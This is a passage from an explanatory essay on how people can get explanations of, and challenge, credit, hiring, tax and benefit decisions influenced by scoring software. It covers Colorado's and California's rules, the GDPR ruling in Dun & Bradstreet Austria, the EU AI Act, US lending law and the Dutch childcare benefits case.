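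Neither state's rules do much to help a taxpayer whose return a model has flagged. California's rules apply to businesses. Colorado's list includes essential government services and public benefits but doesn't mention tax audits. Colorado's law also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, which could cover some flags on benefit claims too.

### Will Colorado enforce its law?

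Colorado's law replaces a 2024 AI act that never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the older act, and the US Department of Justice also filed a complaint against the act. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to KPA, which sells workplace compliance services. The legislature then passed the new law, and the governor signed it in May.

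KPA thought the lawsuit had lost its immediate practical effect once the act was replaced. But Staney reported on December 3 that enforcement was still on hold under a court order that lasts until two weeks after the judge rules in xAI's challenge. The attorney general's rules had been adopted by that date but were not yet final.

The law's duties are therefore due to begin on January 1, though the state may be unable to enforce them then. Even without the court order, an employer would face only a limited risk at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and rejected applicants get no new right to sue. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

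An employer that waits for the court could still have trouble showing that it complied. For at least three years after a decision, companies must keep the records needed to show compliance with the law. If the state asks about a January rejection eleven months later, nobody will be able to reconstruct what a recruiter looked at in one minute of review.

Business groups mostly object to the low threshold and the short time to prepare. In July, CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, complained that Colorado's threshold was "significantly lower" than California's and asked for rules to raise it. The comparison is accurate, but the legislature deliberately wrote the law to apply when a model influences a decision, rather than only when it replaces human judgment. Rules that raised the threshold to California's level would have exempted many of the employers the law was meant to cover.

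The US Chamber of Commerce made a narrower objection to the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general to bring the presumption back to the statutory standard, which requires an output to affect the outcome. The presumption will sometimes apply to a score that a manager saw and ignored, but only the employer can show that the manager ignored it, and the rules let the employer do so.

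Crenshaw also asked for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules are published, or for a grace period or staged deadlines. The complaint about timing is the stronger one, because the attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before the law takes effect, and a small employer may need longer than that to find out which of its products produce scores. As Crenshaw points out, a promise to focus on the worst violations doesn't bind the state later. Banking and technology groups also raised the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

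By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. An EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing on October 26.

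## What an explanation has to cover

The woman who scored 588 fell into the bank's referral band, where the software recommended refusal and a loan officer signed the decision. If she asks why she was refused, a full answer has to explain how the software calculated 588 and what the officer did with that score.

The bank could easily give her only half of the explanation. A letter that mentions her debts and a missed payment explains the score, but the officer may have refused her because the bank allows only eight approvals for people in her range and colleagues had already used them. Another letter might say that the officer carefully assessed her case and found her income too low, but leave out that the score made the officer look for a weakness. Both letters could be accurate, but neither would tell her whether to pay off a debt, correct her record or apply again next month.

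### Reason codes for one refused loan

A reason code is a short standard statement of a factor that lowered a person's score, such as "recent missed payment". On a simple scorecard, a bank can identify these factors by looking at the points given for each one.

| Factor | Her file | Her points | Highest possible | Average of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in the past year | One missed | 107 | 130 | 124 |
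| Monthly debt repayments | 45% of income | 112 | 140 | 119 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | 110 | 130 | 113 |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | 129 | 160 | 124 |
| Length of credit history | 9 years | 130 | 135 | 121 |
| Total | | 588 | 695 | 601 |

The obvious method is to count how many points she fell short of the maximum on each factor. Income then comes first with 31 points, followed by debts (28), the missed payment (23) and time in the job (20), so the bank would tell her that her income is too low.

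But compared with the average applicant who just passed, she gained points for income and credit history, and lost 17 on the missed payment, 7 on debts and 3 on time in the job. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but the one with people who just passed is a better answer to her question, because she wants to know why the bank refused her and accepted them, and hardly anybody gets the maximum.

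In more complex models, a missed payment may count heavily for one applicant and barely at all for another, so no factor has a fixed number of points. Developers often use Shapley values instead, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added to the calculation. The result looks like a list of points, but it still depends on which other applicants the bank uses for comparison.

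### The smallest change that would have been enough

Reason codes don't tell her how much would have to change. A counterfactual explanation does, by stating what would have had to be different for the result to change. She needed 12 more points, and on this scorecard any one of these would have been enough:

- no missed payment in the past year (23 more points, for a total of 611);
- debt repayments of 35% of her income instead of 45%, or €240 less a month (14 more points, for a total of 602);
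- two years in her job instead of eight months (12 more points, for a total of exactly 600).

Software that looks for the smallest change in points would choose her job, and she would have to wait 16 months. But if she missed the payment nine months ago, it will drop out of the one-year window in about three months, and she could then reapply with 611 points without paying off anything. If the missed payment is a mistake, she only needs someone to correct the record. So the bank would help her more by listing several changes than by choosing one.

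Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation for the GDPR in 2017, partly because a company can give it without revealing how its model works. But it covers only the score. At 611 points the software would recommend approval, but she would still be in the referral band, so an officer could refuse her. The bank might also raise its cut-off to 620 before she reapplies. The bank can truthfully tell her that the recommendation would have been different, but not that she would have got the loan.

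If the officer refused her because the eight approvals had run out, the counterfactual for that part of the decision is that she would have needed to apply earlier in the month, and few banks would tell her that in a letter.

### Explaining a place in a ranking

This method works much less well for a ranked list. Suppose a job applicant comes 58th out of 1,000 with a score of 78. The recruiter opens only the top 50 files, and the applicant in 50th place scored 81. Four more points would have put her in the top 50. But the same CV might come 30th for the next vacancy and 90th for the one after that, so she can't use the four points to judge what she needs next time.

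The employer also can't give everyone useful advice of this kind. If the next 50 people on the list all gained four points, the recruiter would still open only 50 files, and the score needed to be among those 50 would rise. At the bank, everyone who reaches 600 gets a recommendation for approval, however many others do.

Reason codes have a similar weakness. An applicant's CV may have nothing wrong with it and still rank below 57 others. The employer can't send her those CVs, but it could tell her how many people applied, what score the 50th person had, and what most of the top 50 offered that she didn't. If 41 of them had used a particular planning program, for example, she would at least know to learn it.

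Language models make decisions even harder to explain. In Privacy International's tests, identical copies of one CV scored on both sides of a cut-off of 6. For the copies below it, running the software again could have reversed the result without any change to the CV. The reasons that such a product prints beside the score are also newly generated text, so they may describe the CV well without being what produced the score.

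### Reasons written after the decision

No scorecard shows how the officer reached their part of the decision. If the woman complains three weeks later, the officer will reopen her file to look for a reason and will almost certainly find one. Eight months in a job is a good reason to hesitate over a loan, but the officer may have thought of it only after seeing her score of 588, or only after she complained.

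An officer who misstates a score's influence on a decision may be unaware of it rather than lying. In the American hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some participants who said the AI's advice was unimportant to them still changed their choices a great deal when the advice changed. Asking people afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out how far a score influenced them.

The bank can check a stated reason against other files. Suppose 20 applicants in the referral band had been in their jobs for less than a year, but they scored above 600, so the software recommended approval. If the officers approved 18 of them, a short time in the job probably didn't decide the woman's case.

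Notes made before the officer sees the score are better evidence, and so is an automatic log of the documents the officer opened. The log can show that the officer never opened the payslips, though not what the officer was thinking. In October 2026, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made a similar request to Colorado's attorney general. Thornhill's comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, proposes reasons specific to each decision and records of what human reviewers actually considered.

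### A phone contract for €10 a month

Europe's main ruling on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the Court calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK asked the agency, Dun & Bradstreet, how it had assessed her. It replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this didn't let her understand the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK sued again.

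The Viennese court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had given CK for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated in the same way in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have checked whether the explanation was true.

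Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the company used and how it arrived at the result. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because few people could follow either. The company must explain its model even if the model is complicated. The Court reasoned that people can't use their Article 22 right to contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it.

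The Court added that the Viennese court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court doesn't use the term. The Court gives it as one acceptable method but doesn't require it.

The Court was right that a formula alone would be useless to most people. The woman with 588 points couldn't learn from the bank's formula, which turns the odds of repayment into points, that a missed payment had lowered her score. But the expert's list was meant to let CK check what the agency told her. "Equal weighting" is short and easy to understand, but the Viennese court saw clear signs that it didn't describe the assessment that lost her the contract.

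The Court of Justice dealt with this in two ways. CK could use her ordinary right of access to get the credit profile the agency had prepared for the phone company. If that profile differed from the favourable one she had received, the agency would have to explain the difference. A counterfactual would also be easier to verify than a general list of criteria, because a court could have the agency rerun the model with the changed data.

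Austrian law generally refused access if it would compromise a company's trade secrets, but the Court ruled this out. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. This is fairer than letting the company judge its own claim, but it is slow. CK was still waiting for an explanation more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

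The ruling covers decisions that count as automated under Article 22. If an employee of the phone company had properly considered CK's application, the company could have argued that it owed her no explanation of the logic. She could still have asked for her personal data, but a copy of her score wouldn't show how the employee had used it.

### Fines for standard letters

Data protection authorities have fined companies that didn't explain credit refusals. In September 2025, Hamburg's commissioner reported a €492,000 fine against a financial company (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000*, 2025). The company had rejected credit card applications without human intervention and answered questions about them with boilerplate (datenschutz notizen, *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*). Berlin's commissioner had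 earlier fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated credit card refusal (IAPP, *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*).

An Austrian case came closer to covering both halves of the explanation. An energy supplier rejected a customer because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. In September 2025, the Austrian authority ruled that the agency's scoring was an unlawful automated decision and ordered both companies to disclose information, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. If the order had covered only the agency, the customer might not have learned how the supplier used the score.

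The authorities treated the decisions in all three cases as automated, so a bank whose officers look at each application could send the same standard letter and argue that these rulings don't apply to it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act applies even when a decision isn't solely automated. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

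This wording covers both parts of a signed decision. The logistics company would have to tell the applicant that its software had compared her CV with the advertisement and given her 64 points, and that a recruiter had seen the score and rejected her. If the main reason was a three-year gap in her work history, the company would presumably have to mention that too. She would then know there had been a mistake, because she had worked throughout those three years.

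Recital 171 of the Act describes the right more narrowly, limiting it to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Companies will probably rely on that word to argue that their reviewers made up their own minds. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so it is unclear whether courts will accept the argument.

Only the deployer owes this explanation, and an employer may know little about how a vendor's model produced the 64. The Act requires vendors to give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output, but not reasons for each applicant. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it won't help taxpayers whose returns are selected by a model for an ordinary audit. The high-risk rules it depends on don't apply until December 2027.

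### What American lenders must tell refused applicants

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a scorecard made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet the required score or its internal standards.

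The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two methods for choosing the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people at or slightly above the cut-off, as in the last column of the bank's table. The other compares them with the average for all applicants. Under the first method, the bank would cite the woman's missed payment and her debts rather than her income.

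The commentary also deals with decisions that combine a score and a person's judgement:

- If the score alone leads to refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score.
- If the applicant passes the score and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.
- If the score falls in a middle band and an officer refuses the loan after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both.

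The woman with 588 points is in the middle band, so an American bank would have to give her reasons from both the scorecard and the officer's review. No other rule discussed here deals so directly with the two parts of a signed decision. But the commentary says that giving more than four reasons in total is unlikely to help, and the notice doesn't have to show whether each reason came from the software or the officer. She wouldn't learn how much the score influenced the decision, or that the bank had reached its limit of eight approvals.

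If the lender used a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties. The lender must name the agency, disclose any credit score it used and list the main factors that lowered the score. It must also state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it. Applicants then know which questions to ask the lender, but they still have to deal with both organisations.

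The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on guidance, because the statute and Regulation B impose it.

### Colorado's 30-day disclosure

The Colorado General Assembly has extended a similar duty to hiring and other fields. If software materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the product's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the product used. The deployer can withhold trade secrets but must tell the person it has done so.

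The statute doesn't expressly require deployers to give the reasons for a decision. An August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have filled much of this gap. Deployers would have had to disclose the principal reasons, the person's score if it was one of them, any inference behind the result and the data that led to that inference, and the role of human reviewers. A deployer that couldn't explain how the software had influenced the decision would have broken the law, which would have been a serious problem for an employer whose vendor supplies only a number.

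The draft's sample notices were less demanding. In one, an employer tells a software developer that it used an automated system to decide on her promotion and that two people reviewed the decision. The notice lists her past performance scores and technical assessment as the main reasons. It doesn't mention what the reviewers looked at, whether they agreed with each other or whether they could have promoted her. An employer whose reviewers had clicked "confirm" without opening her file could send the same notice.

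Another example concerned an employer that used software to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The draft explained how notices under federal credit reporting law could cover the other 77, but it gave no sample of the reasons they should receive. An employer would most need a sample in this case, because each applicant's chance of an interview depended on the other applicants. The draft allowed deployers to add figures on how other people had scored, which would help.

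Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to several disclosure duties in the October draft, which preceded the final rules. That draft treated a person's score or rank as personal data that the deployer must hand over on request. Crenshaw wanted deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, because people might use the scores to figure out how a model works and then manipulate its results.

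One score reveals very little about a model, and the woman couldn't reconstruct the bank's scorecard from her score of 588. Someone who collected thousands of scores and the matching applications might learn more, particularly about fraud detection software. But a category such as "application data" wouldn't help the job applicant, who needs to see that the software recorded a three-year gap.

The October draft also required deployers to name each source of data, including the original source of any data supplied by a broker. Crenshaw argued that the statute couldn't mean this, because a list of categories would be pointless if the deployer had to name every source. This argument isn't convincing, since the statute lists "categories" and "sources" separately. A better objection is the practical one that a small employer may have no way of finding out where a broker bought its data.

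### California's right of access

In California, a person can ask what the software was for, how it processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the business must also explain in advance whether the output is the only factor and what part people play in the decision.

These duties are more detailed than those in Colorado's statute, but a business doesn't owe this explanation if its reviewer meets California's test for human involvement. California's rules therefore have the same gap as the GDPR. The applicant with the misread dates could get a detailed explanation from a company that rejected her automatically, but these rules wouldn't entitle her to one if a recruiter had read her application and believed the software's dates.

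### Are candidate scores consumer reports?

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the recruitment software company Eightfold AI in California. They argue that its candidate scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The act was written mainly to regulate credit agencies, but it also covers companies that regularly gather or evaluate information about people for employers to use in hiring decisions.

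According to the complaint, Eightfold rates candidates from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job, using data well beyond what they submit. Eightfold denies gathering information from social media and says it relies on data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide.

That dispute matters because an employer can analyse its own applications without becoming a credit reporting agency. If Eightfold only supplies the software for that analysis, its scores look more like the employer's own notes. If it combines the applications with information from elsewhere and sells the resulting assessment, it looks much more like a background-check company. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that took a view similar to the plaintiffs', but it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

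The plaintiffs want applicants to be able to see the scores and dispute mistakes. They don't have to prove that the scores discriminate, which has been difficult in the case against Workday. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer normally needs an applicant's permission to obtain a consumer report. It must also send the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of the report.

The timing would matter a lot to the applicant with 64 points, because she could point out the misread dates before the recruiter signed anything, while she could still get an interview. The company, however, would have to send reports to hundreds of people and wait for replies before finishing its shortlist. The reports also wouldn't show what the recruiter did with them, so even if the plaintiffs won completely, applicants would learn only about the software's part in the decision.

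### How much a tax authority can keep secret

A tax authority has a better reason for secrecy than a bank or an employer does. If it flags every deduction above €2,000 and publishes that limit, people who invent deductions will claim €1,990. Even individual explanations can reveal the limit, because a tax adviser with 500 clients can compare who received a letter and who didn't. The GDPR lets governments restrict the right to information to protect tax collection, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

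This is a good argument for hiding the limit, but not for hiding whether a model exists. A British tribunal considered that question in Elsbury v Information Commissioner. In December 2023 the tax adviser Thomas Elsbury asked HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, about its use of AI in checking companies' claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it. Later it refused to confirm or deny that it held any.

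The Information Commissioner accepted HMRC's new position, but in August 2025 the tribunal overturned that decision and ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information. The tribunal thought secrecy could damage taxpayers' trust and discourage companies from making legitimate claims. HMRC could still argue for withholding the details.

The ruling seems right, since knowing only that an office uses AI doesn't help anyone tailor a false claim. Elsbury also worried that staff might be using language models to write to taxpayers. If an official signs a refusal that a model drafted, the reasons in the letter are also the model's output, and the taxpayer can't tell whether they were ever the official's own.

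In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in a case about property valuations for local tax, which authorities often calculate with software. If an owner disputes a value that results wholly or partly from an automated process, the authority must make its data, choices and assumptions available for checking. Because the rule covers partly automated processes, this duty applies even when an official signs the decision. Secrecy would also do little to prevent manipulation, because owners who know that floor area counts still can't change the recorded figure.

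The SyRI case was harder because the system looked for fraud. The Dutch government kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour. In 2020 a court ruled that the law behind the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into people's private lives, but it did not order the government to publish every indicator.

A tax office could keep secret the exact limit that triggers a check and still tell a taxpayer that it is checking a deduction because the amount is much larger than last year's. If the office also selected some returns at random, advisers would find it harder to work out the limit from their clients' letters. In a dispute, a judge could inspect the limit in private, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets.

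An official has to know the reason for a decision before anyone can pass it on. The officials in the Dutch childcare benefits case had only a score, so they couldn't have told parents why the model had selected them.

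## How a person can challenge the decision

Even with a full explanation, a person who wants a different result has to find someone with the power to change it. They can ask the organisation to correct its data or review the decision. They may also be able to appeal to a tribunal or an ombudsman, complain to a regulator or sue for discrimination.

Suppose three people want to challenge decisions made about them. A 52-year-old man ranked 400th out of 1,000 applicants for a job, and the recruiter opened only the top 50 files. A mother must repay €12,000 in childcare benefit because she did not pay €300 of her share of the costs. A borrower scored 588, 12 points below the bank's cut-off.

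The job applicant starts in the weakest position because he doesn't know that software ranked him. His rejection email mentions only a strong field of candidates. Anyone in the EU can ask an employer for a copy of the data it holds on them, which should include a match score, but few people would ask for a score they have never heard of. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, even if a recruiter signs the decision.

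### Correcting the data

If the missed payment on the borrower's file is a mistake, correcting it will raise her score to 611, and the software will recommend approval. Mistakes like this are fairly common. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About a quarter disputed an error that could matter to a lender, and 13% of all participants had a different score after the agencies made corrections. For about one person in 20, the score changed by more than 25 points.

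A right to correction normally covers facts, not the conclusions a model draws from them. Colorado's new law expressly excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from the right. If every entry in a borrower's file is true, she can't have a score of 588 corrected, even if she would certainly repay the loan. This limit is reasonable because a score that people could change by objecting to it would be useless to lenders.

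Facts and opinions are harder to separate in hiring. An applicant can correct a factual entry such as "three-year gap in employment", but "limited experience in planning" is an opinion, even if the software generated it from the same misread dates. The applicant therefore needs a new assessment as well as a corrected date. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules for the new law (2026) would have required companies to repeat the decision-making process with the correct data and send the person the result.

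The draft also made some errors easier to prove. If a company got the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's word that it was wrong would be enough. Under the October draft, a company that didn't hold the data itself had 15 days to list every third party that did. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted companies to have 45 days and to name only their direct supplier. That would be easier for the company, but a person might then have to trace a wrong entry from one data broker to the next.

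In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that he couldn't use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's privacy law includes a general right to correct data, but that the new regulations on automated decisions don't mention it.

A correction doesn't help the mother, because she did leave €300 unpaid. It may not help the job applicant much either. If the software overlooked one of his certificates, correcting that might move him from 400th place to 180th, but the recruiter opens only 50 files.

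### Why a second review can repeat the first

Suppose the borrower's data are correct and she asks for a human review. A second loan officer opens the same file and sees the same score of 588 beside a recommendation to refuse. The cut-off is still 600, and if the bank has already used its eight approvals for people in her range, the second officer can't approve her either, though the bank can then write to her that two people have considered her case.

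In an example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a customer applies for a store's credit card at the checkout, the software rejects the application, and the customer asks for a human review. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. Under the draft, the reviewer could then confirm the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. This is odd, because the same draft defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome.

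In another example, a landlord's software predicts that a tenant won't pay the rent, and the landlord decides not to renew the lease. The tenant sees from the data that the software counted violations of the rental agreement but didn't record that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The reviewer has to consider this new evidence, because running the software again would repeat the mistake. The tenant could supply the evidence only after seeing the data. Contestability, Kerry Thornhill's comment on the rules, also makes the point that a right to review is little use unless people can identify the grounds of a decision.

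A second reviewer is also less likely to find errors than the first, because the first has already caught the ones that are easy to see in the file. Suppose an office's software wrongly recommends 200 refusals and the first reviewers catch 100 of them. A second group, equally good but working from different evidence, might catch 50 of the other 100. If the second group gets only the same file, it may catch hardly any.

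New documents can make a large difference. In 2004 the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the US tax agency, studied people who had asked the agency to reconsider an audit of their Earned Income Tax Credit. About 43% of them received more credit than the audit had allowed, and on average those people got 96% of what they had claimed. These figures cover only people who asked, so they don't show that 43% of all the audits were wrong. Some claimants may have lost credit in the audit because they missed the agency's first letter and so sent no proof.

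### Forty-five days in Colorado

Under the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026, a company must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in the review. AFSA, a trade association of lenders, wrote in its letter *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) that the proposed deadlines matched those in California's privacy law.

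The ban on AI assistance stops a company from using a model to check another model's output or draft the reviewer's reasons. The first score, 588, will probably still be in the file, because the statute requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the output and its main factors. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and not "default to the system output". This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the score after a minute reaches the same result as one who agrees after an hour's work.

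To make the difference visible, the August draft would have required companies to record the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review and the evidence available. Their reply to the person would have had to give reasons specific to that evidence. Where feasible, the reviewer would have had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. The attorney general revised the draft in October and again before adopting the rules.

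A review deadline that works for loan applicants may be too long for job applicants. The company has 30 days to tell the applicant about the software, so if he asks for a review on day 30, the answer can arrive 45 days later, on day 75. By then the employer may have filled the job. Under the August draft, companies were to suspend the original decision during a review "where possible", but an employer can hardly keep a job open for two and a half months because one of 950 rejected applicants has objected.

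The right also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules define when a company may decline a review. Under the August draft, whether a review was reasonable would have depended on the cost and the company's size, weighed against the harm to the person, the value of looking at more evidence and whether anyone could reverse the decision. The company would have had to prove that a review was unreasonable. A review would have been presumed reasonable for a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing.

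### Opting out in California and contesting under Article 22

When software replaces human decision-making, California lets a business choose between two safeguards, according to Zweifel-Keegan. It can let people opt out and use another process, or let them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Opting out can protect people from the software's cut-off, but they have to choose it without knowing how they would have scored. People who appeal know the result, but the reviewer starts from a refusal.

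The man who came 400th might get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. A business doesn't have to offer either if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The exception makes some sense, because an employer can't easily compare people who took a test with people who opted out of it. But the man would need evidence about the other applicants to show that the software discriminates, and the employer benefits most from the exception while nobody has that evidence.

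In the EU, Article 22(3) gives people the right to contest a decision only if it was solely automated. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. The company normally has a month to respond and can extend this by two months. The article doesn't require the reviewer to come from outside the team that made the first decision.

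If the loan officer read everything carefully but relied on a wrong entry, the borrower can have the entry corrected, but she has no right under Article 22 to contest the decision. To claim that right, she may have to argue to the bank that its first review was careless.

### How Dutch courts dealt with the childcare cases

The mother accepts the data but disputes the rule that turns an unpaid €300 into a debt of €12,000. Correcting the file or giving it to another official won't change that rule, so she needs a judge. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, parents first had to file an objection with the tax authorities. They could then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes.

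For years she would have lost at every stage, because the Council of State accepted the tax authorities' all-or-nothing reading of the law and the district courts largely followed it. Once a judge established that she hadn't paid the €300, it would have made no difference that she had acted in good faith or couldn't afford the repayment.

The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 concluded that the law had not required such harsh treatment, and that the administrative courts had helped to keep it in place for years. The judges thought that parliament had left them no choice. Courts have to apply even harsh laws, and these judges could expect the Council of State to overturn a more lenient ruling.

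On October 23, 2019, the Council of State changed its interpretation and ruled that parents who had paid part of the costs could be entitled to a proportionate benefit. It also ruled that the authorities had to weigh the consequences for the parent before reclaiming money. Suppose the mother's childcare cost €12,500 and the state covered 96% of it, or €12,000. If she paid only €200 of her €500 share, the total paid would be €12,200. Her benefit would then be 96% of that, or €11,712, and she would have to return €288.

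In 2021 the Council of State published a review of its own role, which found that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. The head of its judicial division apologised to the parents.

In an appeal of this kind, the court doesn't review the risk model. The mother's case was about her €300, so the judge had no particular reason to ask why the tax authorities had picked her file. Parents also had trouble finding this out themselves. When some finally received their files in late 2019, many pages were almost entirely blacked out.

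The national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, acted faster than the courts. In August 2017 he published a report on 232 families whose benefits the authorities had stopped. He called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. He could look at the whole group, not only each parent's paperwork. But an ombudsman can only make recommendations, and the government did not begin compensating these families until an advisory committee repeated the recommendation in November 2019.

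### What a regulator can do

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on the nationality of childcare benefit applicants, including in the system that selected risky applications. A regulator can demand internal documents and examine thousands of cases together, which none of the parents could have done. But the tax authorities paid the fine to another part of the state, and it didn't cancel any parent's debt.

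A complaint therefore suits someone who wants the organisation to change its system more than someone who needs a loan next month. Its success also depends on the regulator having time to investigate. In Colorado, where only the attorney general can enforce the new law, the legislature set aside $46,190 for it for the budget year ending in June 2027, assuming it would need two-fifths of one additional full-time employee. Enforcement could begin only halfway through that year, but the state still can't investigate many complaints with so little extra staff.

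The attorney general doesn't have to offer the 60-day grace period to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that ignores one request for review will probably get a letter, but one that ignores requests as a matter of policy could be sued immediately.

### One rejection is almost no evidence

The man who came 400th suspects that the employer's software favours younger people. In an earlier example, 6% of applicants under 40 and 3.5% of those aged 40 or over reached the top 50, so the software rejected 94% of the younger group and 96.5% of the older one. Applicants in both groups were almost equally likely to be rejected, so his own rejection is very weak evidence of age bias.

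Even a long run of rejections wouldn't help him much. If the same percentages applied to ten separate vacancies, about 70% of older applicants and 54% of younger ones would miss the top 50 every time. Seeing the difference clearly requires comparing hundreds of applicants, which normally only the employer or the vendor can do.

The rules on the burden of proof partly make up for this. In an American disparate impact case, the applicant must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to use a less harmful alternative. In the EU, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none.

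Both systems require some evidence at the start. The Court of Justice considered this requirement in 2012 in the case of Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin whom a German company had rejected twice. She had no right to learn whom the company had hired or why. But the Court held that a national judge could treat a company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. This gives employers a reason to answer, though an employer whose answer would reveal discrimination may still risk refusing.

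Group data can also help people who complain individually. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a statistical study of the childcare benefits case. The Institute found that the authorities had selected parents of foreign origin more often, and that this was enough to presume discrimination. When a parent complained, the tax authorities then had to prove that they had not discriminated against that parent. This seems the best way to divide the work, because an institution with access to the records does the statistics once and hundreds of parents can rely on them.

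A collective action can serve the same purpose if the court orders disclosure of the right data, which can be difficult to get. In Mobley v. Workday, the plaintiffs have scores but no ages to compare them with. Under the GDPR, people can also ask a non-profit to complain or sue for them, which spares each person the cost of a lawyer.

### Who pays, the vendor or the deployer?

If the man finds evidence of discrimination, he still has to decide whom to sue. The vendor may have trained a model that gives older people lower scores, but the employer decided to read only 50 files. Each can blame the other, and each has documents he would need.

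Colorado's new law sets rules for existing state discrimination claims when software materially influenced the decision. A person challenging such a decision can sue the software's vendor, the organization that used it (the deployer), or both, and the court divides the fault between them according to what each did wrong. The vendor is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the vendor intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract.

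The outcome could therefore depend on the vendor's manual and advertising. If the manual warns employers not to reject anyone on the score alone, and this employer did so anyway, the vendor would argue that the employer misused the product. The applicant could respond by citing the vendor's website if it promises that recruiters will "only ever read the best 50". Courts will have to be careful with manuals that prohibit what the sales staff recommend.

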